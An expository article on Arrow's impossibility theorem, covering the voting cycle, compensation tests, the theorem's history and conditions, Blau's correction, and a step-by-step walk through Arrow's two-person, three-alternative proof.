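# Arrow's impossibility theorem on combining individual rankings into a social ranking

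## The question Arrow asked in 1950

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach decisions from the preferences of its members. The American economist Kenneth Arrow (1921–2017) considered procedures that take each person's ranking of some options and return a single ranking for the group. He wrote down a few conditions that such a procedure ought to meet, among them that no one person dictates the result. He then proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all of them for every combination of rankings people might hold. The proof appeared in 1950, and modern social choice theory grew out of it. Arrow was writing for economists, and he asked whether the separate preferences of people who disagree can be combined into a coherent account of what is better for their society as a whole. This question covers elections, which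 people often describe as the theorem's subject, but it is broader.

### Three voters and a cycle

In the 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow observed that dictatorship and fixed custom can be as consistent as any single person's choices, because each involves only one will. Voting and markets have to combine many wills, and the result may be inconsistent. Arrow illustrated the problem with a community of three voters and three policies: disarmament, cold war and hot war.

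| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | disarmament | cold war | hot war |
| Voter 2 | cold war | hot war | disarmament |
| Voter 3 | hot war | disarmament | cold war |

Suppose the community votes on the policies two at a time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, so disarmament wins by 2 to 1. Voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war, so cold war wins by 2 to 1. A consistent ranking would then place disarmament above hot war, but voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament, so hot war wins by 2 to 1. The majority's preferences form what social choice theorists call a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is coherent.

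Arrow wanted the community to choose as economists suppose a consumer does, by ranking all the options once and for all and then taking the highest-ranked one available. These votes yield no such ranking, because whichever policy the community picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

Legislatures often reach a decision by voting on proposals in pairs, with the winner of each vote facing the next proposal. If these voters first choose between disarmament and cold war, disarmament wins and then loses to hot war. Starting with cold war against hot war leads to disarmament, and starting with hot war against disarmament leads to cold war. So whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Arrow thought that recent Congresses had shown this pattern in their votes on federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both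 public and parochial schools.

The cycle can also occur with many voters. Maskin (2019), in *The Economics of Kenneth J. Arrow*, describes a town that may build a bridge, build a tunnel or do nothing. Of its citizens, 35% rank the options bridge, tunnel, nothing; 33% rank them tunnel, nothing, bridge; and 32% rank them nothing, bridge, tunnel. The bridge then beats the tunnel with 67% of the vote, the tunnel beats doing nothing with 68%, and doing nothing beats the bridge with 65%.

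### Why economists wanted a social ranking

Nineteenth-century utilitarians judged policies by adding up everybody's happiness, or utility, and choosing the policy with the largest sum. By the middle of the twentieth century most economists had given this up. The sum requires interpersonal comparisons, which compare one person's level or gain of well-being with another's, and nobody had found a way to measure such things. Arrow shared this doubt and, according to Maskin, did not think any experiment could test a claim like "This hurts me more than it hurts you".

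Economists could still recommend a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Arrow used the example of an excise tax on one commodity to show the limits of this criterion. Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably could benefit everyone. Many redistributions would do so, but they favor different groups, and society has to choose one before it can act. Arrow also saw no reason to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless one has already decided that the status quo deserves moral protection.

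In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round the difficulty, and John Hicks put forward the same criterion that year. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Under the compensation test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead (*Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). The winners don't actually have to pay the losers. The test is attractive because it requires knowing only which bundles of goods each person prefers, without weighing one person's happiness against another's.

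Two years later Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can rank *y* above *x* and *x* above *y* at the same time. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) illustrate this in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* with a small example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people, Adam and Eve, each prefer one unit of wheat and one of cotton to two units of either.

| | Adam has | Eve has |
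|---|---|---|
| State *x* | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| State *y* | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |
| *y*, if Eve gives Adam 1 cotton | 1 wheat, 1 cotton | 1 cotton |
| *x*, if Adam gives Eve 1 wheat | 1 wheat | 1 wheat, 1 cotton |

A move from *x* to *y* helps Eve and hurts Adam. But at *y* Eve could give Adam a unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to what he had at *x*, and she would have exactly what she had at *x*. So *y* passes the test against *x*. But *x* also passes against *y*, because at *x* Adam could give Eve a unit of wheat, which would leave her better off than at *y* and him just as well off.

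Scitovsky proposed counting a change as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This removes the contradiction but leaves pairs like this one unranked.

Just and colleagues argue that the reversal matters very little in practice. They show that when society's production possibilities stay fixed, a reversal can arise only if one of the goods is "inferior" for somebody, meaning that the person wants less of it as their income rises, and that it cannot arise if the winners actually compensate the losers. This supports using the test in practice but doesn't answer Arrow's objection. He had already granted that for many preferences neither the voting cycle nor the reversal occurs. He objected to relying on a method that yields a coherent ranking for some preferences and not for others, when nobody has grounds to rule out the bad cases in advance. He set out to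 show that the problem was general, and that no cleverer method of voting or compensation would avoid it.

### Orderings, profiles and social welfare functions

Arrow needed a precise definition of a method before he could prove something about every possible method. He began with a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, which he labelled *x*, *y*, *z* and so on. These are candidates in an election and complete social states in welfare economics. A social state specifies who has which goods, how much work each person does, how much society invests in each line of production, and how much it spends on collective activities, including "the erection of statues to famous men".

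One relation, *R*, describes preferences. The expression *xRy* means that *x* is at least as good as *y* in the eyes of whoever is doing the ranking. Arrow required two things of it:

- Any two alternatives are comparable: for all *x* and *y*, either *xRy* or *yRx*, or both.
- Comparisons are transitive: if *xRy* and *yRz*, then *xRz*.

A relation with both properties is an ordering, or a ranking that allows ties. Strict preference, *xPy* ("*x* is preferred to *y*"), means that *yRx* does not hold. Indifference, *xIy* ("*x* is indifferent to *y*"), means that *xRy* and *yRx* both hold.

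Strict preference is transitive because *R* is. Suppose *xPy* and *yPz*, but not *xPz*. Then *zRx*. Since *xPy* implies *xRy*, the transitivity of *R* gives *zRy*. But *yPz* means that *zRy* does not hold, which is a contradiction. An ordering therefore cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences. If society prefers disarmament to cold war and cold war to hot war, an ordering must put disarmament above hot war, but the majority prefers hot war to disarmament.

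An ordering does not show how strongly anyone feels. The notation is the same for a voter who slightly prefers *x* to *y* and one who very strongly prefers *x* to *y*. Arrow intended this, given his view of utility.

Each person *i* in a group of *n* people has an ordering *Rᵢ*. A profile is a list of these orderings, *R₁*, …, *Rₙ*, one for each person, such as the table of three voters above. An aggregation rule assigns a social preference, written *R* without a subscript, to each profile it covers. Arrow called such a rule a social welfare function only if its result is always an ordering. Majority voting on pairs is therefore an aggregation rule, but it is not a social welfare function if it has to cover profiles like the one in the table.

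Social welfare functions in this bare sense are easy to find. One always copies person 1's ordering. Another returns the same ordering whatever people think. Arrow associated this second case with Plato, since it treats the social good as independent of what people want. The theorem comes from asking for a function with more attractive properties.

Maskin gives a practical reason for requiring a complete ranking from society, even though society needs only a decision. When the ranking is made, nobody may know which alternatives will prove feasible. With a full ordering, society can take the best alternative if it is available, the next best if it isn't, and so on.

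### Tastes, values and Bergson's function

Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which rank social states by what that person consumes in each, from their values, which also include general standards of fairness or envy. Envy counts because he allowed for people who care only about their income relative to others. The market responds only to tastes, but the individual orderings that Arrow's social welfare function takes as input record values. Someone who believes in equality may therefore rank social states by how equal their incomes are.

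Arrow did not think the line between the two was sharp, since a person may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as their own. He also did not think logic could settle which preferences deserve to count. Most people feel that some preferences are about things that are none of the holder's business. Arrow did not dispute this feeling, but he pointed out that there is no formal difference between disliking factory smoke over one's own garden and disliking other people's religion on another continent. Counting the first and ignoring the second is itself a value judgement, and he thought a general theory had to include people's values about values.

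The term "social welfare function" predated Arrow. The economist Abram Bergson had introduced the idea in 1938, and Paul Samuelson had developed it in 1947. A Bergson function starts from an ethical view about how well-being should be distributed and, given people's tastes, ranks social states accordingly. A citizen who believes in equal shares and one who believes in reward for effort would therefore have different Bergson functions. Arrow's function deals with this disagreement, and he described it as, in effect, a method of choosing which Bergson function to apply.

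A second difference later became the subject of a long dispute. Maskin notes that Bergson and Samuelson took people's preferences as fixed. Arrow wanted a rule that would also produce a ranking if those preferences were different, so some writers call his function a constitution.

### From a theory of the firm to a theorem

Arrow came across the majority cycle years before he saw any use for it, according to Kelly (1987), *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*. As a doctoral student at Columbia University, he was trying to work out how a firm with several owners chooses its investments when the owners have different expectations about the future. He supposed that they vote their shares, asked whether the majority's preference was transitive, and found within a couple of tries that it was not. He assumed that this was well known and considered it a nuisance because it spoiled his theory of the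 firm.

In 1947 he moved to the Cowles Commission, a research institute for mathematical economics at the University of Chicago. There he worked out that majority voting produces a consistent ranking when voters judge parties by their place on a line from left to right. About a month later he found that the economist Duncan Black had just published the same idea in a journal.

The decisive conversation took place at the RAND Corporation in California, which the US Air Force had set up to advise it. Researchers there were applying game theory, the mathematics of strategic conflict, to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The philosopher Olaf Helmer was uneasy because the theory gives each player a utility function, and he didn't see what that could mean for a country, which is not a person. Arrow answered that Bergson's social welfare function dealt with this, and Helmer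 asked him to write an explanation.

Arrow began the write-up from orderings instead of utilities. He already knew that majority voting would fail, so he tried other rules. He was fairly sure he had tried the points system many clubs use, now called the Borda count. None worked, and he began to suspect that no rule could. His first proof assumed that nobody may dictate the social ranking of even a single pair of alternatives. He expected that a rule with different dictators for different pairs would avoid the impossibility, and he tried to construct one for clarity. He failed because, under transitivity, a dictator over one pair becomes a dictator over others. He saw the whole proof one sleepless night, a couple of weeks after the first version.

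Accounts differ on when this happened. Maskin puts the summer at RAND in 1949, while RAND (2017)

An obituary of Arrow gives the date as 1948. The earlier date must be right, since Arrow mentions in the 1950 paper that he had read a version to the Econometric Society in December 1948. Dimand (2023), in *The emergence of social choice at the Cowles Commission, 1948-1952*, traces the confusion to a much-reprinted reminiscence in which Arrow misremembered the dates.

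Arrow recalled in the interview with Kelly that thirty or forty people heard that first presentation. One of them, the economist David McCord Wright, objected that Arrow had left freedom off his list of essential social values. Arrow had called his result an impossibility theorem, but Tjalling Koopmans, his superior at Cowles, found that too pessimistic, so Arrow called it the "possibility theorem" in print. The longer version, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, came out in 1951 as a Cowles monograph and also served as Arrow's doctoral dissertation.

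Others had studied voting long before Arrow. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet did so in France in the 1780s, Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) in the nineteenth century, and Black in the 1940s. Condorcet discovered the cycle, which Arrow later rediscovered without knowing Condorcet's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), all four examined the properties of particular procedures. Arrow instead started from properties that one might want and asked which procedures have them.

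Starting from properties let Arrow cover every social welfare function in one proof, including those nobody has ever thought of using. There are too many to test one by one, even with two people and three alternatives, the smallest case in which the problem arises. Three alternatives can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so two people can produce 13 × 13 = 169 profiles. A social welfare function assigns one of the 13 orderings to each profile, so there are 13¹⁶⁹ different functions, a number with 189 digits.

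## The conditions on a rule for combining rankings

Arrow's conditions rule out every one of these functions, and they do the same for any larger finite number of people. His original list, from 1950, has five conditions, and the theorem he based on them contained a mistake. The version in textbooks today goes back to the 1963 second edition of his book. Arrow called the conditions value judgements and accepted that people could question them, but he thought each one looked reasonable.

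### The five conditions of 1950

Condition 1 requires a social welfare function to cover every "admissible" profile, meaning every profile consistent with what is already known about people's preferences, rather than every conceivable one. Arrow assumed that people might rank at least three of the alternatives in any way. He had economics in mind, where economists often assume that people care only about their own consumption and prefer more to less. That rules out many orderings, but Arrow showed that people could still rank some three alternatives in any way. In his example, two people share ten units of each of two goods.

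| | Person 1 has | Person 2 has |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 5 of good A, 1 of good B | 5 of good A, 9 of good B |
| *y* | 4 of good A, 2 of good B | 6 of good A, 8 of good B |
| *z* | 3 of good A, 3 of good B | 7 of good A, 7 of good B |

Between any two of these states, each person has more of one good and less of the other, so the assumptions allow either person to rank the three states in any order. The function must return an ordering for all 169 profiles, which pairwise majority voting fails to do.

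Condition 2 is positive association of social and individual values. If society prefers *x* to *y* at some profile, and *x* then rises in some people's orderings and falls in nobody's while nothing else changes, society must still prefer *x* to *y*. Arrow reasoned that the function should describe social welfare and not "illfare", so extra support for an alternative must not count against it. A textbook chapter, *Arrow’s impossibility result*, describes a rule that would violate the condition. One member of a group holds opinions that everyone else finds unacceptable or very strange, so the group ranks every pair the opposite way from that member. If that member moves *x* up, *x* drops in the group's ranking.

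Condition 3 is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For any set *S* of alternatives and any two profiles, if each person orders the members of *S* the same way in both profiles, society must make the same choice from *S* in both. When *S* contains only *x* and *y*, the social ranking of the two depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*. Arrow supported the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are cast. He thought officials should cross the candidate's name off every ballot and determine the winner from the names that remain. The condition excludes the Borda count and other points systems. It also means that every acceptable method amounts to some form of voting on pairs, because the results for pairs determine the whole social ordering. Much of the later controversy over the theorem concerns this condition.

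Condition 4 requires that the function not be imposed. A function is imposed if, for some pair of distinct alternatives, *xRy* holds at every profile. Society can then never prefer *y* to *x*, even if every member does, and in Arrow's phrase "some preferences are taboo". The condition excludes the fixed ranking that he associated with Plato and a function that always ranks all the alternatives as equally good. Arrow admitted that the condition was stricter than his argument needed. The argument would still hold if a society settled some pairs in advance, provided that it left the ranking of three alternatives open. He saw conditions 2 and 4 together as the political counterpart of consumers' sovereignty in economics. He called this counterpart citizens' sovereignty because the orderings record values as well as tastes.

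Condition 5 requires that the function not be dictatorial. A dictator is a person *i* such that, for all *x* and *y*, *xPᵢy* implies *xPy*, whatever orderings the other people have. Arrow excluded dictatorial functions because he wanted a collective method of choice.

### Why society must respect a unanimous preference

Arrow derived unanimity from conditions 2, 3 and 4 as the first step of his proof, rather than listing it as a separate condition.

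1. Since the function is not imposed, there is some profile at which society prefers *x* to *y*. The people themselves may disagree about the pair at that profile.
2. Raise *x* to the top of everyone's ordering and leave the rest of each ordering alone. By positive association, society still prefers *x* to *y*.
3. Everyone now prefers *x* to *y*. By independence, nothing else about the profile matters to the social ranking of this pair.
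4. So society prefers *x* to *y* at every profile where everyone does.

Economists call the conclusion weak Pareto. It can't be derived without positive association. The group that always contradicts its strange member satisfies independence, and its ranking is not imposed, since that member can make it rank either alternative above the other. But when all its members prefer *x* to *y*, the group ranks *y* above *x*.

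Step 2 also requires the function to be defined for the new profile, in which *x* is at the top of every ordering. It is defined there if people may rank three alternatives freely, but may not be if there are more alternatives and only some orderings are admissible.

### Blau's correction

Arrow's 1950 theorem is that if people are free to order at least three of the alternatives in any way, then every social welfare function satisfying positive association and independence is either imposed or dictatorial. Arrow wrote out the proof for two people and three alternatives. He reasoned that if no suitable function can order three alternatives, none can order a larger number.

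In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau showed that the theorem, as Arrow had stated it several years earlier, is false when there are more than three alternatives. According to *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* (Cato, 2013), Blau's criticism also applied to a separate proof that Ken-ichi Inada had published in 1954.

An example with four alternatives and two people shows the problem. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be three possible routes for a new road, and *w* the option of building no road. Each person may rank the routes in any way, but it is known in advance that each either wants a road and puts *w* below all three routes, or opposes one and puts *w* above all three. Suppose society ranks the routes as person 1 does, and puts *w* at the top or the bottom as person 2 does.

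This rule satisfies all five of the 1950 conditions:

- It returns an ordering for every admissible profile, and people can order *x*, *y* and *z* freely.
- For each pair, society copies one particular person's ranking, so positive association and independence both hold.
- That person might rank the pair either way, so the rule is not imposed.
- Person 1 has no say over whether a road is better than none, and person 2 has no say over the route, so neither is a dictator.

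Person 1 dictates the ranking of *x*, *y* and *z*, as Arrow's proof for three alternatives requires. But a dictator over three alternatives need not be a dictator over all four, so the step from three alternatives to more is invalid.

The rule works only because some preferences are ruled out. Suppose person 2 could like one route and dislike another, ranking *y* above *w* and *w* above *x*, while person 1 prefers *x* to *y*. Society would then prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *w* and *w* to *x*, which is a cycle. A rule with different dictators for different pairs, like the one Arrow once tried to construct, can therefore avoid the impossibility only if people's preferences are suitably limited.

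In the 1963 edition Arrow therefore required the function to cover every logically possible profile. He also replaced positive association and non-imposition with weak Pareto. Economists disagreed about how serious Blau's criticism was. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted it but argued that the essence of Arrow's argument survived, and objected that Blau's own version needed far stronger assumptions than Arrow's. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, call the error minor and add that Blau's version contained a redundant axiom, as Arrow had pointed out.

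The corrected theorem does not apply directly to the selfish consumers of the 1950 paper, because their preferences are restricted. Le Breton and Weymark surveyed later work on such cases and found that some version of the impossibility usually still holds. The main exception occurs when the alternatives lie on a single line, such as amounts of one public good, and each person's preferences have a single peak along it.

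### The standard conditions and the theorem

In the modern list, the conditions apply to any aggregation rule, and the requirement that the result be an ordering is a separate condition. Arrow had built that requirement into his definition of a social welfare function.

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile, that is, for every list of *n* orderings of the alternatives.
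- **Social ordering:** the result is always an ordering.
- **Weak Pareto:** for all *x* and *y*, if *xPᵢy* for every person *i*, then *xPy*.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** for all *x* and *y*, if each person ranks *x* against *y* in the same way in two profiles, then society also ranks *x* against *y* in the same way in both.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person *d* such that, for all *x* and *y* and at every profile, *xP_dy* implies *xPy*.

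Arrow's theorem then reads: *if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.*

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle every possible profile of preferences, for a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed group of people. Arrow's argument for this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was that society chooses the rule before it knows what people prefer. The argument no longer justifies covering every profile when some preferences are known not to occur. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, the rule doesn't need to cover the case in which somebody wants a smaller slice.

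Arrow thought weak Pareto was beyond dispute, except perhaps "on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The new statement of independence mentions only pairs of alternatives, whereas the 1950 statement covered choices from any set. The difference doesn't matter if the social preference is an ordering, because the ranking of pairs then determines the choice from every larger set.

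The theorem holds only when the number of people is finite. Cato credits Blau with discovering that an infinite population can have a rule that satisfies all the conditions. The theorem still holds when everyone must submit a strict ranking, meaning one without ties. Le Breton and Weymark note that the standard proofs need only simple changes to cover this case.

When nobody's ranking contains ties, copying one person's ranking satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, and by the theorem no other rule does. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) therefore presents the result as a description of dictatorship, the only kind of rule that satisfies both Pareto and independence.

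### Five rules that each break one condition

For each of the five conditions, there is a familiar rule that breaks it and satisfies the other four, so no condition follows from the others and the theorem needs all five. The rules in the table apply to three or more alternatives and an odd number of people, at least three.

| Rule | Condition it breaks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering | Some profiles produce a cycle |
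| Borda count | Independence | The ranking of two alternatives can depend on where voters place a third |
| A fixed ranking | Weak Pareto | Society keeps its ranking even when everyone prefers the reverse |
| One person's ranking | Non-dictatorship | Society always agrees with that person |
| Pairwise majority, for single-peaked profiles only | Unrestricted domain | The rule gives no result for other profiles |

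The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the Borda count breaks independence with an example of three voters and four candidates. A candidate earns four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. Voter 1 then moves B to last place, which lowers B's total to 9 and puts A ahead with 10. The social ranking of A and B has reversed, although every voter still ranks A against B as before. The Borda count satisfies the other four conditions. Its totals always produce an ordering, and if everyone prefers A to B, A earns more points than B from every ballot.

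A rule that always gives the same social ranking does not make a dictator of someone who happens to agree with that ranking. A dictator's preferences must agree with the social ranking at every profile. Since the domain is unrestricted, it includes profiles at which the same person holds the opposite view, yet the social ranking stays the same.

The last rule in the table depends on a result that Duncan Black published in 1948. A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed along one line so that each person has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Black showed that pairwise majority always produces an ordering when the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The rule respects unanimity and compares alternatives only one pair at a time. It has no dictator, because each voter is outvoted in some profile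 in the domain.

### Why two alternatives escape

The theorem requires at least three alternatives because two of its conditions are easy to meet when there are only two alternatives. Majority voting between *x* and *y* always produces an ordering, possibly a tie, because a cycle needs at least three alternatives. Independence holds automatically because there is no third alternative whose position could matter. Majority voting between two alternatives therefore satisfies all five conditions whenever there is more than one voter.

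The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds positively to votes. Responding positively means that if *x* is tied or ahead and one voter shifts in its favour, *x* must win.

### What counts as a dictator

A dictator in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences always become society's. When the dictator is indifferent between two alternatives, the rule may rank them on some other basis. Person 1 is still a dictator if the rule breaks person 1's ties by following person 2's ranking, by reversing that ranking, or by favoring the alternative with more equal incomes.

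Non-dictatorship also demands very little equality. In pairwise voting, a shareholder with 49 votes out of 100 is not a dictator, because the others can win if they all vote together. Anonymity is a more democratic condition, which requires the result to stay the same if people swap orderings with each other. Any rule that satisfied anonymity and the other four conditions would have no dictator, so the theorem shows that no such rule exists.

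The definition doesn't require a dictator to have any power either. Michael Morreau, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem, imagines a committee member called Zelig who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. The committee has three members and decides by pairwise majority. Whenever Zelig prefers *x* to *y*, his neighbour does too, and their two votes are a majority. The committee therefore shares every strict preference Zelig has, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only follows other people. Aanund Hylland made a related point in 1986 about theories that consider only one profile, where a "dictator" may simply be someone who was on the winning side of every issue in a perfectly democratic vote.

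Zelig can be a dictator only because the committee never faces a profile in which he disagrees with both other members. An unrestricted domain includes such profiles, and in them the other two would outvote him under majority voting. A dictator on an unrestricted domain gets their way on every pair of alternatives, even when everyone else prefers the opposite.

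## Arrow's proof for two people and three alternatives

In the 1950 paper, Arrow proved his theorem for the smallest case, in which two people rank *x*, *y* and *z*. He supposed that some social welfare function satisfies all five of his original conditions, derived three facts about it, which he called consequences, and found a profile at which they contradict each other. Orderings below run from best to worst, so "*x*, *y*, *z*" puts *x* first. It may help to read *x* as disarmament, *y* as cold war and *z* as hot war, because two of the proof's profiles come from Arrow's example of the voting cycle.

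### When person 2 does not object

Under Consequence 1, if both people prefer *x* to *y*, so does society, and the same holds for any other pair. Arrow derived this unanimity result from positive association, independence and non-imposition.

Consequence 2 is about a person who can win a disagreement. Suppose society prefers *x* to *y* whenever person 1 prefers *x* to *y* and person 2 prefers *y* to *x*. Then society prefers *x* to *y* whenever person 1 does, even if person 2 agrees or is indifferent. Only positive association is needed here:

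1. Take any profile at which person 1 prefers *x* to *y*. Person 2 may have any ordering, for example *x*, *z*, *y*.
2. Move *x* to the bottom of person 2's ordering, which makes it *z*, *y*, *x*. Person 2 now prefers *y* to *x*, so by assumption society prefers *x* to *y*.
3. Put *x* back where it was. It has risen in person 2's ordering and nothing else has changed, so by positive association society still prefers *x* to *y*.

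### When the two people disagree

Under Consequence 3, society must be indifferent between *x* and *y* if one person prefers *x* to *y* and the other prefers *y* to *x*. A rule that gave both people equal weight might well produce this indifference, but none of the five conditions requires equal weight. Arrow derived the result from the much weaker requirement that nobody be a dictator.

Suppose Consequence 3 is false. Then there is a profile in which the two people disagree about some pair of alternatives and society prefers one to the other. Label the people and the alternatives so that person 1 and society prefer *x* to *y* while person 2 prefers *y* to *x*.

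So far, society is known to prefer *x* to *y* at one profile where person 1 prefers *x* to *y* and person 2 prefers *y* to *x*. By independence, the social ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*. Society must therefore prefer *x* to *y* at every profile where the two people disagree in this way, so person 1 prevails on *x* over *y*.

Now let person 1 have the ordering *x*, *y*, *z* and person 2 the ordering *y*, *z*, *x*. Society prefers *x* to *y* because person 1 prevails on *x* over *y*, and it prefers *y* to *z* because both people do. Strict preference is transitive, so society also prefers *x* to *z*, even though person 2 prefers *z* to *x*. By independence, person 1 therefore prevails on *x* over *z* at every profile.

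Arrow repeated this argument four more times, with a new profile each time. The first row of the table is the step just described.

| Person 1's ordering | Person 2's ordering | Person 1 already prevails on | Both people prefer | So person 1 also prevails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *z* | *y*, *z*, *x* | *x* over *y* | *y* to *z* | *x* over *z* |
| *y*, *x*, *z* | *z*, *y*, *x* | *x* over *z* | *y* to *x* | *y* over *z* |
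| *y*, *z*, *x* | *z*, *x*, *y* | *y* over *z* | *z* to *x* | *y* over *x* |
| *z*, *y*, *x* | *x*, *z*, *y* | *y* over *x* | *z* to *y* | *z* over *x* |
| *z*, *x*, *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* | *z* over *x* | *x* to *y* | *z* over *y* |

In every row the two people agree about one pair and disagree about the other two. The previous step showed that society must follow person 1 on one of the disagreements, so by transitivity it must also follow person 1 on the other. The social ordering in each row is therefore the same as person 1's.

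Person 1 now prevails on all six ordered pairs of the three alternatives: *x* over *y*, where the argument started, and the five in the last column. By Consequence 2, person 1 also gets their way when person 2 doesn't object. Society therefore shares every strict preference that person 1 has, which makes person 1 a dictator and violates condition 5.

If society had sided with person 2 at the start, the same steps with the two people exchanged would have made person 2 the dictator. So society can't take either side. It also can't leave the pair unranked, because any two alternatives in an ordering are comparable. The two alternatives must therefore be tied, which is Consequence 3.

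Without independence, the argument would fail before the first row. Take the Borda count with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and let person 1 prefer *x* to *y* while person 2 prefers *y* to *x*. If their orderings are *x*, *z*, *y* and *y*, *x*, *z*, then *x* beats *y* by 5 points to 4. If their orderings are *x*, *y*, *z* and *y*, *z*, *x*, then *y* beats *x* by 5 points to 4. Under the Borda count, a person who gets their way in one disagreement over *x* and *y* may not get it in another, so the proof would have no general power over that pair to extend to other pairs.

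### The profile with no possible social ordering

Arrow finished with a profile in which person 1 ranks the alternatives *x*, *y*, *z* and person 2 ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. These are the orderings of voters 1 and 3 in the example of the cycle.

- Both people prefer *x* to *y*, so by Consequence 1 society prefers *x* to *y*.
- Person 1 prefers *y* to *z* and person 2 prefers *z* to *y*, so by Consequence 3 society is indifferent between *y* and *z*.
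- Person 1 prefers *x* to *z* and person 2 prefers *z* to *x*, so by Consequence 3 society is indifferent between *x* and *z*.

No ordering fits all three results. If society prefers *x* to *y* and is indifferent between *y* and *z*, it must prefer *x* to *z*. Otherwise *zRx*, and since *yRz*, transitivity would give *yRx*, which contradicts *xPy*. But the results also require society to be indifferent between *x* and *z*. Therefore, no social welfare function for two people and three alternatives satisfies all five conditions.

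Society ranks *z* level with both *x* and *y*, so if ties are transitive, it must also rank *x* level with *y*, even though both people prefer *x* to *y*.

Majority voting between two people gives these results. At this profile, *x* beats *y* by two votes to none, and the other two contests are tied at one vote each. Majority voting fails here because its ties are not transitive. With only two voters, it never produces a cycle of strict preferences, since one alternative can beat another only if nobody opposes it.

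This is the only step of the proof that needs ties to be transitive. Each row of the table needs only transitive strict preference, and the arguments for Consequences 1 and 2 don't need the social preference to be transitive. If society's strict preferences had to be transitive but its ties did not, Consequence 3 would still hold, but the final contradiction would not follow. This is why rules that allow non-transitive ties can satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

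### The same proof from the modern conditions

The modern list of conditions replaces positive association and non-imposition with weak Pareto. Consequence 1 is then an assumption, but the argument for Consequence 2 no longer works, because it relied on positive association. The argument from the first row of the table can replace it. That argument uses only the fact that person 2 ranks *y* above both *x* and *z*, so it holds however person 2 ranks *x* against *z*. Society therefore prefers *x* to *z* whenever person 1 does, whether person 2 objects, agrees or is indifferent.

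The other rows work the same way, and one more row deals with *x* over *y*. In that row, person 1 has the ordering *x*, *z*, *y* and person 2 has the ordering *y*, *x*, *z*. Both prefer *x* to *z*, and person 1 prevails on *z* over *y*, so society prefers *x* to *y*. The argument again does not use person 2's ranking of *x* against *y*.

Yamamoto (2023), in *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem*, made the same observation while writing out the two-person case entirely in formal logic. The derivation covers all 169 profiles and runs to 2,313 lines. It starts with a profile at which the two people disagree about a pair and considers every way society might respond. A tie violates transitivity, siding with either person makes that person a dictator, and leaving the pair unranked violates comparability. Arrow's argument uses the same cases. Refuting the tie takes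 100 lines, while showing that person 1 becomes a dictator takes more than a thousand, because Yamamoto traces person 1's power one profile at a time.

A computer can also check this case by search. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems*, considered only rankings without ties, both for the two people and for society. That leaves 6 × 6 = 36 profiles but about 10²⁸ possible functions, far too many to list. Their program assigned a social ranking to one profile after another and backtracked whenever an assignment violated unanimity or independence. In less than a second, it found that only two functions satisfy both conditions, one that copies person 1's ranking and one that copies person 2's.

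### More alternatives and more people

Blau showed that Arrow's step from three alternatives to more is invalid when some preferences are inadmissible. Eichinger (2009) sets out Blau's counterexample in *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*. In it, a person called Glutton determines how society ranks three alternatives, and a majority of the others decides whether the fourth goes above or below them.

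The table shows where the argument fails in such cases. In the road example, *x*, *y* and *z* are routes, *w* is the option of building nothing, and person 1 decides between routes. Extending person 1's power from *x* over *y* to *x* over *w* requires replacing *z* with *w* in the first row. Person 2 would then need the ordering *y*, *w*, *x*, which ranks building nothing below one route and above another. Nobody in the example can hold that ordering, so person 1's power does not extend to *w*.

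This obstacle disappears if people may hold any ordering. Replacing *z* with *w* in the same table shows that a person who prevails on *x* over *y* prevails on every pair among *x*, *y* and *w*. That person therefore prevails on *x* over *w*, so the table for *x*, *w* and *z* shows that they also prevail on *w* and *z*. The same argument extends to further alternatives, so the proof for two people covers three or more alternatives.

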